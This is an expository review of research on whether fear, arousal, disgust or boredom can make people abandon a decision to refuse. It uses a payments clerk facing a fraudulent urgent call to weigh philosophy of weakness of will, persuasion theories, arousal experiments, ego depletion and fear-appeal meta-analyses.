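# Can strong emotion override a decision to refuse? Evidence from persuasion and social-engineering research

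## What it would mean for emotion to override judgement

Emotional override is the idea that a strong feeling can make people grant a request they had decided to refuse, even though on reflection they still think refusing was right. This matters wherever a refusal protects something. Social engineering means getting money, access or information by deceiving or pressuring people instead of breaking technical defences, so it depends on somebody giving in. The same weakness would matter for human oversight, which is a person's power to check, approve, refuse or stop what an automated system does.

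The strongest form of the claim is that some feelings do not come from reasoning and cannot be removed by it. On this view, a person may have heard every argument for a request, found them all unconvincing and decided to refuse, yet still give in once fear, disgust or boredom grows strong enough.

Few people would dispute that emotions can persist against a person's own judgement. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call such emotions "recalcitrant". *The cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions* gives the examples of people who fear a neighbour's dog they judge harmless, or stay angry about a remark they know was innocent. It is less clear how special these emotions are. Pendoley (2023), in *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, argues that emotions usually do respond when beliefs change, and that beliefs can be just as stubborn. People also don't always act on such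 emotions, and plenty who are afraid of flying still board the plane. For emotion to override judgement, it must change what a person does, and recalcitrant emotions are no evidence that it does.

Suppose a payments clerk works at a firm where nobody may release money to a new account without first ringing the supplier on the number on file. She agrees with the rule and has decided to follow it. Late one afternoon, a man rings, says he is the finance director, and tells her that if this payment does not go out now, the company will miss payroll and everyone will know why. She is frightened and releases the money.

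### Four explanations of what the clerk did

Perhaps the fear changed her mind about the facts. She found the caller's story likelier than she would have on a quiet morning, or a missed payroll came to seem worse than a broken rule, and by the time she released the money she thought it was the right thing to do. Her action then matched her judgement, and it was the judgement that had moved. (If the same lie would have fooled a perfectly calm clerk, the emotion did no work at all.)

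She may instead have kept her belief and acted against it, thinking "I shouldn't be doing this" while she did it. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, and some have denied that it happens. Sarah Stroud and Larisa Svirsky review the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008). R. M. Hare held that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something will do it if they can. On that view, the clerk either did not really think she should refuse or was unable to, like Medea, whom Hare took to be helpless before her own passions. If Hare is right, no one freely acts against a refusal they still believe in, and emotion can override a refusal only by changing the person's belief or by compelling them.

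Stroud and Svirsky doubt that Hare's two categories cover every case, and the counterexamples are hard to dismiss. Michael Bratman's Sam is deep into a bottle of wine and sincerely says that it would be best to abstain. J. L. Austin imagined a diner who calmly takes two portions of ice cream when only one is his share. Austin's diner is also a problem for the emotional claim. People act against their better judgement without any strong feeling, so a broken resolution is not by itself a sign that emotion was the cause.

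Richard Holton's account of weakness of will fits the clerk more closely. Holton defines it as unreasonably giving up a resolution, an intention formed in advance to withstand feelings a person expects to have later. A ring-back rule is something like a resolution made by a whole firm. Alison McIntyre adds that people who give up a resolution may still believe they should have kept it, or may drop that belief too and tell themselves the resolution was never that important. At the moment of payment, someone who rationalises in this way will look just like someone convinced by good reasons, so one would have to ask again once the feeling had gone to tell them apart.

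Alternatively, the clerk may never have weighed anything. Tamar Schapiro describes weak-willed action as abandoning one's "post as deliberator". On this account, it is wrong to look for a mistake in the person's reasoning, because the person stopped reasoning and let inclination take over. If the clerk did this, there may be no clear answer to what she believed during the call, even though at noon she had a view about ring-backs and by evening she would have it again.

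Finally, the feeling may have been right. Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but affection stops him. Nomy Arpaly's Emily thinks she should finish a chemistry doctorate that does not suit her, but quits because she feels restless and sad. Both act against their considered judgement, and both have good reasons that the judgement left out. Traditionalists reply that acting against one's own conclusion is a fault in reasoning even when it turns out well. Losing emotion can also make decisions worse. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes patients who feel less emotion because of injuries to a part of the brain that integrates emotion and thought. In gambling experiments they keep choosing the riskier option, even to the point of bankruptcy, while understanding that it is the worse one.

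Emotion most clearly overrides judgement when someone acts against a belief they still hold. Failing to deliberate also counts, provided the clerk stands by the rule when she does think about it. If on reflection she would be glad she paid, because the director and the payroll were real, nothing was overridden. Changed belief is harder to classify. If the new belief fades along with the fear, emotion has undone a refusal she still endorses, but it did so by changing what she believed, and a fact at the right moment might have stopped it. Calling this an override is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that argument is powerless.

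### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Not all writers on influence define these terms the same way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses persuasion as the broadest term, covering any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason. The paper treats deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it forcibly restricts the listener's choices.

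Whether frightening the clerk counts as manipulation depends on the theory. Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), sorts most theories into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. A frightening call is seldom hidden from the person who takes it, so theories that require manipulation to be covert handle it badly, as they do nagging and guilt trips. The call looks like trickery if the fear is out of proportion to the facts, and like pressure if the caller makes refusing painful. Noggle's "Mistake Account" of 2025 tries to join trickery and pressure. On this account, trickery gives the target a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, and pressure gets the target to act against their better judgement. This distinction is close to the one between a clerk whose belief changed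 and a clerk whose belief did not. Noggle grants that the part about pressure may not convince everyone.

An emotional appeal is a message that tries to persuade by producing a feeling, and it need not be manipulative. Noggle gives the example of a graphic picture of what smoking does, which seems fair even when viewers learn nothing new from it. Whether an appeal is manipulative is also a separate question from whether it works, since a manipulative caller can fail and an honest colleague in a real panic can persuade someone to break the rule.

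Coercion complicates the evidence because a threat can give someone a good reason to comply as well as frighten them. Kiener's *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control what a person does, with the robber's "Your money or your life" as the standard case. Handing over the money is sensible there and doesn't require emotion to override judgement. If the caller threatens the clerk's job, she may well be afraid, but she also has a new reason to pay, and a calm clerk might pay too. Kiener also mentions a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. Most theorists would not call that coercion, but it is a much better candidate for a case where emotion causes the compliance.

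Robert Cialdini and Noah Goldstein, psychologists quoted in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request. This definition leaves open what the person thinks. In *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) use the word more narrowly, to mean going along in public while privately disagreeing. They contrast it with acceptance, where the influence also changes the person's private view, and find that most measures of conformity don't distinguish between the two. A study that only counts released payments can't distinguish between them either.

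### Kinds of feeling, and the numbers researchers report

An integral emotion comes from the decision itself, like the clerk's fear of what a late payment will do. An incidental emotion has some other cause, like dread left over from a medical appointment that morning. Both can affect choices. Lerner and colleagues illustrate incidental emotion with a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, in which people who had read upsetting newspaper stories gave higher estimates of how many people die from various causes, whether or not the stories were related to those causes. They illustrate integral emotion with a traveller who is afraid to fly and drives instead, although driving the same distance is more dangerous.

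Lerner and colleagues write that integral emotions "can override otherwise rational courses of action", but "override" has a weaker meaning there than in the claim about refusal. The nervous traveller took a worse option, but nothing in the example indicates that the traveller had first decided to fly and then drove despite that decision.

Arousal is how activated a feeling makes a person, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. Panic and elation are high in arousal, while contentment and usually boredom are low. Equating "strong emotion" with high arousal would obscure differences between emotions. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activating, but Lerner and colleagues report that fearful people tend to see more risk and angry people less. A result about fear therefore cannot be assumed to apply to disgust, and boredom may need a different explanation.

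Researchers often report their findings as an effect size d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person sits from the average.) Suppose calm clerks rate their willingness to pay at 50 out of 100, frightened clerks rate it at 55, and the standard deviation is 10. Then

d = (55 − 50) / 10 = 0.5

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average frightened clerk is more willing to comply than about 69 percent of the calm ones. But fear may not have changed any clerk's decision from refusing to complying.

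A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If clerks who report more fear also tend to release more payments, the correlation is positive, but the fear may have come from releasing the money.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. If 20 of 100 frightened clerks pay, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 calm clerks pay, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. The ratio is 2.25, where 1.0 would mean no difference. But the frightened clerks are only twice as likely to pay, and the same ratio could describe a rise from 1 percent to a little over 2 percent, so the raw percentages are worth looking for.

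### What a decisive study would have to do

A study that could settle the claim would have to meet four conditions, and the later sections hold their studies against them.

1. Participants first weigh the request and commit to refusing it.
2. Chance decides who gets the emotion and who stays calm.
3. Everyone then faces the same request, with the same facts and the same stakes.
4. The researchers measure belief and action separately.

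Without a prior commitment to refuse, a person who says yes may never have had a view. The study also needs a calm group, because some people reverse themselves anyway, on second thoughts or because somebody asked twice. Only the extra reversals in the frightened group count as evidence that emotion overrode judgement. Holding the request constant is probably the hardest part, because integral fear, which comes from the decision itself, usually arrives with information about a danger, and that information is itself a reason to change one's mind. Researchers can vary how vividly they describe the danger while keeping the facts fixed. They can also use incidental emotion, which comes from an unrelated source and so is easier to separate from the reasons, but this is less like what happened to the clerk.

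Emotion has overridden judgement in the plainest sense if more of the frightened participants give in while still saying that they should have refused. If their beliefs changed along with their actions, the researchers need to ask them again the next day whether they should have refused. The claim is also that emotion can succeed when argument fails, and testing this requires a third group who get the best available argument instead of the emotion.

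Akbulut and colleagues' design meets some of these requirements. They asked participants to rate their view from 0 to 100, randomly assigned them to read cards or talk with one of two versions of an AI system, and asked for their view again. They counted people who crossed the midpoint separately from those who only hardened in their existing view. Then they offered an action with apparent consequences, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. But a rating records an opinion, which falls well short of a commitment to refuse. The study also randomized the type of conversation rather than the emotion. And the petition always matched the view the participant had just stated, so nobody could act against their own belief by signing it. The design does suit the different question that Akbulut and colleagues were asking.

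Belief is hard to measure, even in principle. Asking the clerk just before she pays whether she still thinks refusing is right may restart the thinking that fear had stopped, and asking her just afterwards invites her to justify what she did. Researchers could ask some participants before and others after, which would at least show how much the timing matters.

Researchers can also frighten people only so much in a laboratory. Akbulut and colleagues note that inducing real harm in human experiments is not defensible, and the same applies to real terror. A study that finds no effect of mild fear therefore does not rule out an effect of terror. Most cases of real terror come from actual frauds, where nobody assigned the fear at random or recorded beforehand what the victim had decided.

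## Theories of how strong emotion affects a decision to refuse

### Visceral factors

The economist George Loewenstein's theory of "visceral factors" most directly predicts that strong emotion can override a decision to refuse. In *Out of Control* (1996), he uses the term for hunger, pain, drug craving, sexual desire and strong emotions. Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how much people want particular things. Hunger makes food more attractive, and fear makes escape more attractive.

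As a visceral factor gets stronger, people lose interest in anything that would not relieve it. They also start to prefer relief now to relief later, and to put themselves ahead of others. If this happened to a payments clerk, the clerk would come to care more about ending the call than about following the ring-back rule, and less about trouble the next day than about trouble that afternoon.

Whether a feeling overrides a decision depends on how intense it is. For example, a slightly sleepy person may sensibly leave work early, a sleepier one stays in bed knowing they should get up, and a driver who falls asleep at the wheel hasn't decided anything. Only the person in bed acts against their own judgement, so override occurs at intermediate intensity. Loewenstein notes that extreme fear tends to cause panic or immobility, and a clerk who freezes would not make the payment a scammer requested.

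Loewenstein also states the idea formally. Let a be the strength of a feeling. Let v(x, a) be the value that a person's behaviour places on doing x now, and v_d(x, a) the value the person thinks x ought to have. Take two actions, x and x*, with a stronger feeling a* behind x*. Then

if v_d(x*, a*) = v_d(x, a), v(x*, a*) > v(x, a)

In words, when someone considers two actions equally worthwhile, they tend to take the one with the stronger feeling behind it. The desired value v_d already gives the feeling the weight it deserves, since hunger, for example, is a good reason to eat. The extra pull is any influence the feeling has beyond that. Suppose the clerk, having taken her fear into account, thinks paying is 10 points worse than refusing. She refuses if the extra pull of the fear is 4 points, but if it is 12, she pays while thinking she shouldn't. The theory is hard to refute because nobody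 knows how to measure these quantities in advance, so its defenders can always reply that someone who held out was not frightened enough.

The theory also does not specify which action a feeling favours. A clerk can relieve fear of the finance director's anger by paying, or fear that the caller is a fraudster by hanging up. Loewenstein writes that con men use greed and pity to override people's normal restraint, and that high-pressure sellers insist on an immediate answer because feelings fade. These observations are plausible, but he does not test them.

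His best example of a reversed decision comes from childbirth. In 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia, and a majority preferred to avoid it. None of these women changed their minds before labour began, but most did once it became painful, including women who had given birth before. A month after the birth, their preferences had moved back towards avoiding it. The reversal closely resembles an override, but pain is not an emotion, nobody assigned it at random, and the women may have learned how bad it really was. It isn't obvious that their calm preference deserves more weight than the one they had during labour.

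Loewenstein also describes a study that suggests reasoning can influence such feelings. Ron Gold asked gay men to recall an occasion when they had sex without a condom, pick out the justifications they had in mind at the time, and judge how reasonable these seemed now. Afterwards, 17 percent of them had unprotected sex at least twice, compared with 42 percent of a control group and 41 percent of men who saw informational posters. Examining their own justifications apparently helped the men, while the posters did not. The men had been reasoning at the time, though badly, and they could learn to recognise the bad reasons.

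### What calm people predict about themselves

Loewenstein's theory adds that calm people underestimate how strongly a visceral factor will affect them later, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (Sayette and colleagues, 2008) studied 98 smokers. Some made predictions about a later craving while they were craving a cigarette, and others did so while they were not. Those who were not craving underestimated how much they would value a cigarette during a craving, according to the summary in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*.

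People who expect to resist easily may also take fewer precautions. *The Restraint Bias* (Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, 2009) found in four studies that people overestimate their control over their impulses and expose themselves to more temptation as a result. One study, as The Psychologist reported, followed 55 people who had not smoked for at least three weeks. Those with an inflated sense of their control were less inclined to avoid other smokers and more likely to have relapsed four months later. The researchers did not assign confidence at random, so something else about the confident ex-smokers could explain their higher relapse rate.

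None of this demonstrates that emotion overrides a decision to refuse, because wrongly predicting that you will refuse is different from deciding to refuse and then complying. But it does mean that a calm clerk's sincere "I would never do that" is weak evidence of what she will do when frightened.

The gap also affects memory. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, tired people attributed behaviour mainly to visceral influences such as fatigue, while rested people underestimated those influences and looked for other explanations, even for their own past behaviour. A researcher who interviews the clerk the next morning can therefore learn whether she still endorses the rule, but her account of why she broke it may be unreliable.

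### The sexual-arousal experiments

In the best-known experiment on this gap, reported in *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) randomly assigned 35 male students at the University of California, Berkeley, to three schedules. Eleven men answered questions only when calm. Twelve answered first when aroused and then, at least a day later, when calm. The other twelve answered when calm, then when aroused, then when calm again. The main analysis compares the two states in the 24 men who experienced both.

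In the aroused sessions, the men masturbated in private while looking at erotic pictures on a laptop, and could answer only when they rated their arousal at 75 or more out of 100. Answers ran from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". The average answer rose from 20 to 45 on whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no, and from 5 to 26 on whether they would slip a woman a drug to improve their chances. It fell from 88 to 69 on whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know.

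The men's factual beliefs hardly changed. Their answer to whether a woman can get pregnant if the man withdraws scored 92 in both the calm and aroused states. For the twelve men who returned to a calm state, Ariely and Loewenstein found no statistically significant difference between their new answers and their first calm ones. So arousal changed what the men said they would do, apparently without changing what they knew, and the change faded, which is roughly the pattern that override requires.

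But the men only reported what they would do in imagined situations, and arousal may simply have made them more candid. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that candour should have had the largest effect on the most embarrassing questions, but the effect was not largest there. They also acknowledge that they studied only men, had little control over what happened in the men's homes, and did not measure arousal physically. The study is also limited as evidence about refusal, because the men were the ones who wanted something and nobody was pressing them to agree to anything.

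In *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, Imhoff and Schmidt suggest that the aroused men in Ariely and Loewenstein's study may have clicked carelessly because they had a more complicated task to operate. Careless clicking would have pulled their answers towards the middle of the scale, which fits the averages of about 36 when calm and 53 when aroused on the questions where Ariely and Loewenstein expected an increase. Imhoff and Schmidt tested this explanation in two laboratory experiments, with 84 and 86 men and women, who listened to erotic or neutral stories. Arousal raised scores on the sexual questions but not on questions about other behaviour that people usually hold back from for fear of disapproval, whereas careless clicking should have raised both.

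However, the effect depended partly on excluding some participants. The main analyses left out 16 people in the first experiment and 19 in the second because their reported arousal didn't match their assigned group. Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways. With everyone included, the effect was weaker in both experiments and no longer statistically significant in the second. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that compared sexual arousal with anger, amusement and a neutral state, also found a smaller effect than Ariely and Loewenstein did.

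The effects were even smaller when choices had real stakes. In *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*, Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016) showed 144 men explicit or neutral pictures between choices that could earn them money or snacks. The explicit pictures had a negligible effect on arithmetic, patience, snack choice and gambles over losses. They made men slightly more willing to gamble for gains and slightly more influenced by an irrelevant number on the screen. Looking at pictures for a few seconds is probably a much weaker experience than the one in the 2006 study, but it is closer to what researchers can do in most experiments on emotion.

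These results fit Loewenstein's theory better than the idea that arousal weakens restraint in general. Sexual arousal seems to make people more willing to do things that would satisfy it, but to have little effect on their other choices. If fear works the same way, frightening the clerk should make her pay only when she thinks paying will end the fear.

Arousal may also change what people believe, although the 2006 study suggests that it doesn't. In *The Role of Disgust in Male Sexual Decision-Making*, Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2019) had men at home rate women, both when aroused and when not. When aroused, the men felt less disgust, thought the risk of disease was lower, and were more willing to have sex.

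### When feeling replaces scrutiny

Two-route models of persuasion concern how hard people think about a message. In the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people either examine the arguments (the central route) or rely on cues such as the speaker's authority (the peripheral route). They take the central route when they are both motivated and able to think about the message.

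In this model, the role of emotion depends on how much people are thinking. When they are hardly thinking, a feeling can be a cue, so a request seems right because it comes with a good feeling. When they are thinking hard, they examine the feeling as one more consideration, or it biases which thoughts come to mind. When they are thinking a moderate amount, it can change how much they think. Emotion therefore replaces scrutiny mainly when someone is distracted, hurried or not very interested.

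Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is similar but allows both kinds of thinking at once. People apply simple rules such as "experts are usually right" and go on to careful analysis only if they are still less confident than they want to be. Fear might make the clerk want to be more certain before she acts, so that she thinks harder, or it might take up the attention she needs to think.

Many writers on fraud expect high arousal to make people less likely to refuse, because it draws attention to the promised reward and away from signs of deception. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) describe this view in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*. They add that much of this literature is theoretical, which is why they ran an experiment on arousal and misleading advertisements.

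A prior decision to refuse changes the prediction because, according to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that people reach through careful thought last longer and resist attack better than opinions they pick up from cues. A clerk who has thought about why the ring-back rule exists should be harder to persuade than one who follows it because her manager told her to. Knowles and Linn (2004) point out in *Resistance and Persuasion* that people who notice an attempt to influence them also tend to examine the request more closely, so emotion is most likely to work when the call doesn't seem like an attempt at persuasion.

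If the clerk stops scrutinising the request, she may still be acting on her judgement, but on a worse one, because the caller's title now counts for more than the missing ring-back. Two-route models mostly explain how attitudes change, so they explain little about a clerk who approves the payment even though her attitude hasn't changed.

### Feelings that can strengthen a refusal

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people treat their feelings as information when they make judgments. In an experiment they published in 1983, people interviewed by telephone on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives than people interviewed on rainy days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer began by asking about the weather, because people who noticed where their mood came from stopped treating it as evidence about their lives. Nine later studies by Stevie Yap and colleagues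 (2017) mostly found little effect of mood on life satisfaction, so the 1983 result may overstate how much mood affects these judgments.

If feelings do work as information, the effect of the clerk's fear depends on how she interprets it. She may take it as a sign that the payroll is in danger, or that something is wrong with the call. Disgust at a request would normally count against it. Reasoning can also reduce a feeling's influence, as when one question about the weather leads someone to discount their mood, although a mild mood is much easier to discount than panic.

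Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner's theory of appraisal tendencies explains why fearful people tend to see more risk and angry people less. Each emotion comes with a way of interpreting events, which people carry over to their next decision. Fearful people feel uncertain and at the mercy of circumstances, while angry people feel certain and in control. In a 2003 study that Kircanski and colleagues summarise, anger also led people to make riskier choices and fear led them to make safer ones, even in situations unrelated to the cause of the emotion.

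Frightened people should therefore prefer whichever option looks safer. A good security rule makes refusing look safe, but the man who rang the clerk tried to make it look dangerous. Anger could also lead a clerk to underestimate the risk of paying, though a clerk who is angry with the caller may well hang up. Like Loewenstein's theory, this one can't predict compliance until somebody specifies what the person is afraid of or angry about.

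Reactance theory, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, predicts that pressure often backfires. When people feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose, they want to restore it, and may do so by refusing, thinking worse of the source, or doing the forbidden thing. According to Knowles and Linn, reactance is stronger when the freedom is important and the demand is blatant or arbitrary. On this theory, openly frightening the clerk may work less well than asking her politely.

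In *The Effects of Controlling Language, Fear, and Disgust on Responses to COVID-19*, Ma (2021) tested the theory by randomly assigning 447 people to pro-vaccination messages with high or low levels of commanding language, frightening content and disgusting content. A high level of any of these made people think worse of the source and the message. People's sense that their freedom was threatened, and the reactance that followed, helped explain these reactions and differences in their intentions to get vaccinated. But the participants had not already decided to refuse vaccination, and disliking a message is easier than refusing a caller.

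Reactance also seems to have an upper limit. Knowles and Linn describe work by Kathleen Fuegen and Brehm in which weak threats to freedom provoked no reactance and very strong ones overcame it. If this holds generally, moderate pressure could strengthen a refusal that extreme pressure would overcome. The override claim would then be consistent with reactance theory for a few terrifying sales calls, but not for most.

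### Does resistance run out?

Another theory is that saying no uses up a limited supply of self-control, so repeated requests will eventually exhaust it, even without intense emotion at any one moment. Roy Baumeister and colleagues called this ego depletion in 1998. They seated hungry students in a room that smelled of fresh biscuits and asked some of them to eat radishes and leave the chocolate and biscuits alone. The radish group then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for students who had eaten the chocolate and about 21 for a group with no food.

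In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.62, which seemed to be strong evidence. Critics, including Evan Carter and Michael McCullough, then argued that journals had mostly published positive results, and that correcting for this might leave no effect.

In 2016, Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis organised a direct test in which 23 laboratories followed one plan. The 2,141 participants did either an easy or a demanding letter-spotting task, then a test of attention. The effect was d = 0.04, and the margin of error included zero. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the demanding task didn't tire self-control properly. Vohs then led a study of 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, using procedures that researchers familiar with the effect had helped to choose. That study, published in 2021, found d = 0.06. At that size, the average depleted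 participant does worse than about 52 percent of rested ones, where 50 percent would mean no difference. A twelve-laboratory study by Junhua Dang and colleagues, also published in 2021, found a slightly larger effect of d = 0.10.

These studies largely refute the idea that a few minutes of self-control uses up a limited supply. They did not test weeks of repeated calls or nights without sleep, and people do give in after long pressure. Loewenstein attributes this to the relief that giving in brings. He mentions lawyers who save the damaging questions until a witness is tired and will concede things just to end the session.

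Repetition can also produce the same result with no change in the person at all. If the clerk has a 3 percent chance of slipping on any one call, and the calls are independent, her chance of slipping at least once in 30 calls is

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60

She is as resistant on the thirtieth call as on the first. Readers of a case report that someone "finally cracked" can't tell whether the person's resistance had stayed the same, whether exhaustion had worn it down, or whether the person reasonably concluded that such a persistent caller must have a real emergency.

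Jahedi and colleagues' results also count against the simple theory that a hot emotional system takes over whenever the cool reasoning system is weak. If it did, exciting the emotions and overloading the reasoning should push choices in the same direction. But arousal made men slightly more willing to gamble for gains, whereas an earlier experiment by Deck and Jahedi found that a demanding memory task made people less willing to gamble. If tired people and frightened people both break a rule, they probably do so for different reasons.

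### Predictions for a person who has decided to refuse

Parts of the table extend these theories, because most of the theorists were not writing about requests someone has already decided to refuse, and few discuss boredom.

| Theory | Fear | Disgust | Boredom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visceral factors | Gives in if complying relieves the fear; may freeze if it is extreme | Gives in only if complying ends the disgust | Gives in if "yes" is the quickest way out |
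| Two-route models | Relies more on cues if fear takes up attention; a well-considered refusal should hold better | Depends on how hard the person is thinking | Thinks less, so cues such as authority count for more |
| Feelings as information | Depends on what the person thinks the fear is about | Refuses more firmly if the request seems to be the cause | Loses interest in the request, or in the rule |
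| Appraisal tendencies | Chooses whatever looks safer | Avoids whatever is disgusting | No clear prediction |
| Reactance | Refuses more firmly if the fear feels like pressure; may yield to an extreme threat | Refuses more firmly if the disgust feels like pressure | Refuses more firmly if repeated requests feel like pressure |
| Ego depletion (weak support) | Gives in after long effort to control the fear | Gives in after long effort to control the disgust | Gives in after long effort to stay attentive |

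## Experiments with fear

Most experiments on fear and persuasion use fear appeals, messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. For example, a leaflet might describe how tetanus kills and urge readers to get vaccinated. Psychologists have run these experiments since the 1950s, mostly on health and safety. A smaller number of researchers have frightened people and then asked them for a favour, which is closer to what happened to the payments clerk.

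### How much frightening messages change people

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals at the time, pooling 127 articles that covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each sample, it compared people who saw the most frightening message with people who saw a milder message, a neutral one or none at all. The people who saw the most frightening message ended up closer to what it recommended in their attitudes, intentions and behaviour, by an average of d = 0.29 (margin of error 0.22 to 0.35).

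To see what this would mean for a yes-or-no request, suppose that people's willingness to comply follows a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain threshold says yes. Fear moves the whole curve up by d standard deviations, so that

new rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old rate) + d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. If half of a calm group would agree, the threshold is at the middle of the curve, and a shift of 0.29 raises agreement to Φ(0.29), or about 61 percent. If only 5 percent would agree, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The shift reduces that distance to 1.355, and about 9 percent now agree.

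| Agreement when calm | With d = 0.29 | With d = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 67% |
| 20% | 29% | 34% |
| 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% |

These figures are only an illustration, because many of the studies measured opinions on a scale rather than decisions. In this model, the four extra people in every hundred who agree were already close to agreeing, and anyone far below the threshold still refuses. An average of 0.29 is consistent with fear persuading some waverers and having no effect on firm refusals, but it is also consistent with fear completely overcoming a few firm refusals.

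The higher figure in the table, d = 0.43, is the average for messages that recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination. For repeated actions, such as exercising, the average was 0.21. Releasing a payment is a one-time action, so the higher figure is probably more relevant to the clerk. Loewenstein's theory of visceral factors would predict the difference, since a single action can end the fear quickly, but the smaller effort a single action takes could also explain it. Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that the two groups of studies may differ in other ways.

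They found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. This finding concerns averages, and individual samples varied far more than chance would explain. In one experiment with anti-speeding advertisements, for example, the effect was −0.65.

Emphasising a danger does not seem to be enough to provoke reactance, although reactance theory might suggest that such messages would backfire more often. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses, found no significant difference in reactance between messages about potential losses and messages about potential gains. People who became angry at a message did tend to be less persuaded by it (r = −0.23).

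### Whether fear causes the change

Only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis included any measure of fear. In those 71, people who saw the more frightening message reported more fear (d = 1.00), and the message changed their attitudes, intentions and behaviour (d = 0.30). Because the other 177 samples had no such measure, Tannenbaum and colleagues describe their results as effects of fear appeals rather than of fear, and note that disgust or anger may account for some of them.

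Information may also account for some of the effect, since people who saw no message missed both the facts and the fear in it. These studies therefore mostly fail the condition that everyone face the same request with the same facts.

Research on drivers suggests that frightening people doesn't always change them much. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found that threatening messages greatly increased drivers' fear (r = 0.64). But across the 27 driving-safety samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, the average persuasive effect was only 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero.

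Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had used at least three levels of frightening content. Messages with the most frightening content worked no better than moderate ones (d = −0.05), though the margin of error was wide, from −0.34 to 0.24. This might count against the idea that fear itself persuades, since more fear would then be expected to persuade more people. But the strongest messages may not have produced more fear than the moderate ones, and few of the studies could rule that out.

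*How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* (Dillard and Li, 2020) found that the fear produced by experimental messages was about as intense as the fear people reported in connection with events such as wars and hurricanes. The comparison tested the objection that messages like these are too mild to show what real terror does. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Li and Dillard conclude that more frightening messages will probably persuade more.

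The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Someone who reports being "very afraid" after reading about gum disease may mean something different from someone who says it during a hurricane. Fear of a disease years away also leaves plenty of time to think, while the clerk had a man on the phone demanding an answer.

### When people believe they can act

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is the most influential explanation of when fear appeals work. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* explains that, in this model, people make two judgements in order. They first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they mostly ignore the message.

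If the threat seems large, people judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they are capable of doing it (self-efficacy). People who think they can avert the danger try to do so, which Witte calls danger control. People who feel helpless try to get rid of the fear instead, which Witte calls fear control. For example, they may tell themselves that they can text safely while driving.

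On this model, a frightening call should work best if it also offers the clerk an easy action that seems certain to end the danger. Paying looks like one. But ringing the supplier back is easy too, and it protects her against a danger the caller doesn't mention. Like Loewenstein's theory, the model does not predict which of these a frightened person will choose. It does imply that her training matters, because a clerk who is confident that ringing back works has another way to respond to her fear besides paying.

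*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found the pattern that the model predicts. Strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when people also heard that they could do something effective. When the message gave people little confidence that they could, strong appeals produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the message or reacting against it.

Other researchers agree that efficacy matters but dispute whether fear does anything without it. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, argued that flawed methods had confused the field. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). They concluded that campaigners should not use threatening messages unless pilot studies show that the campaign raises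 efficacy.

Tannenbaum and colleagues, by contrast, found that fear appeals had some effect even without a statement about efficacy, an average of 0.21 compared with 0.43 when one was included. Their analysis includes far more people, but it combines attitudes with behaviour and compares studies that differ in many other ways. The six studies that Peters and colleagues analysed are better designed, but could easily miss an effect as small as 0.21. The disagreement matters a lot for an anti-smoking campaign, because quitting is hard, but less for the clerk, who already knows how to release a payment.

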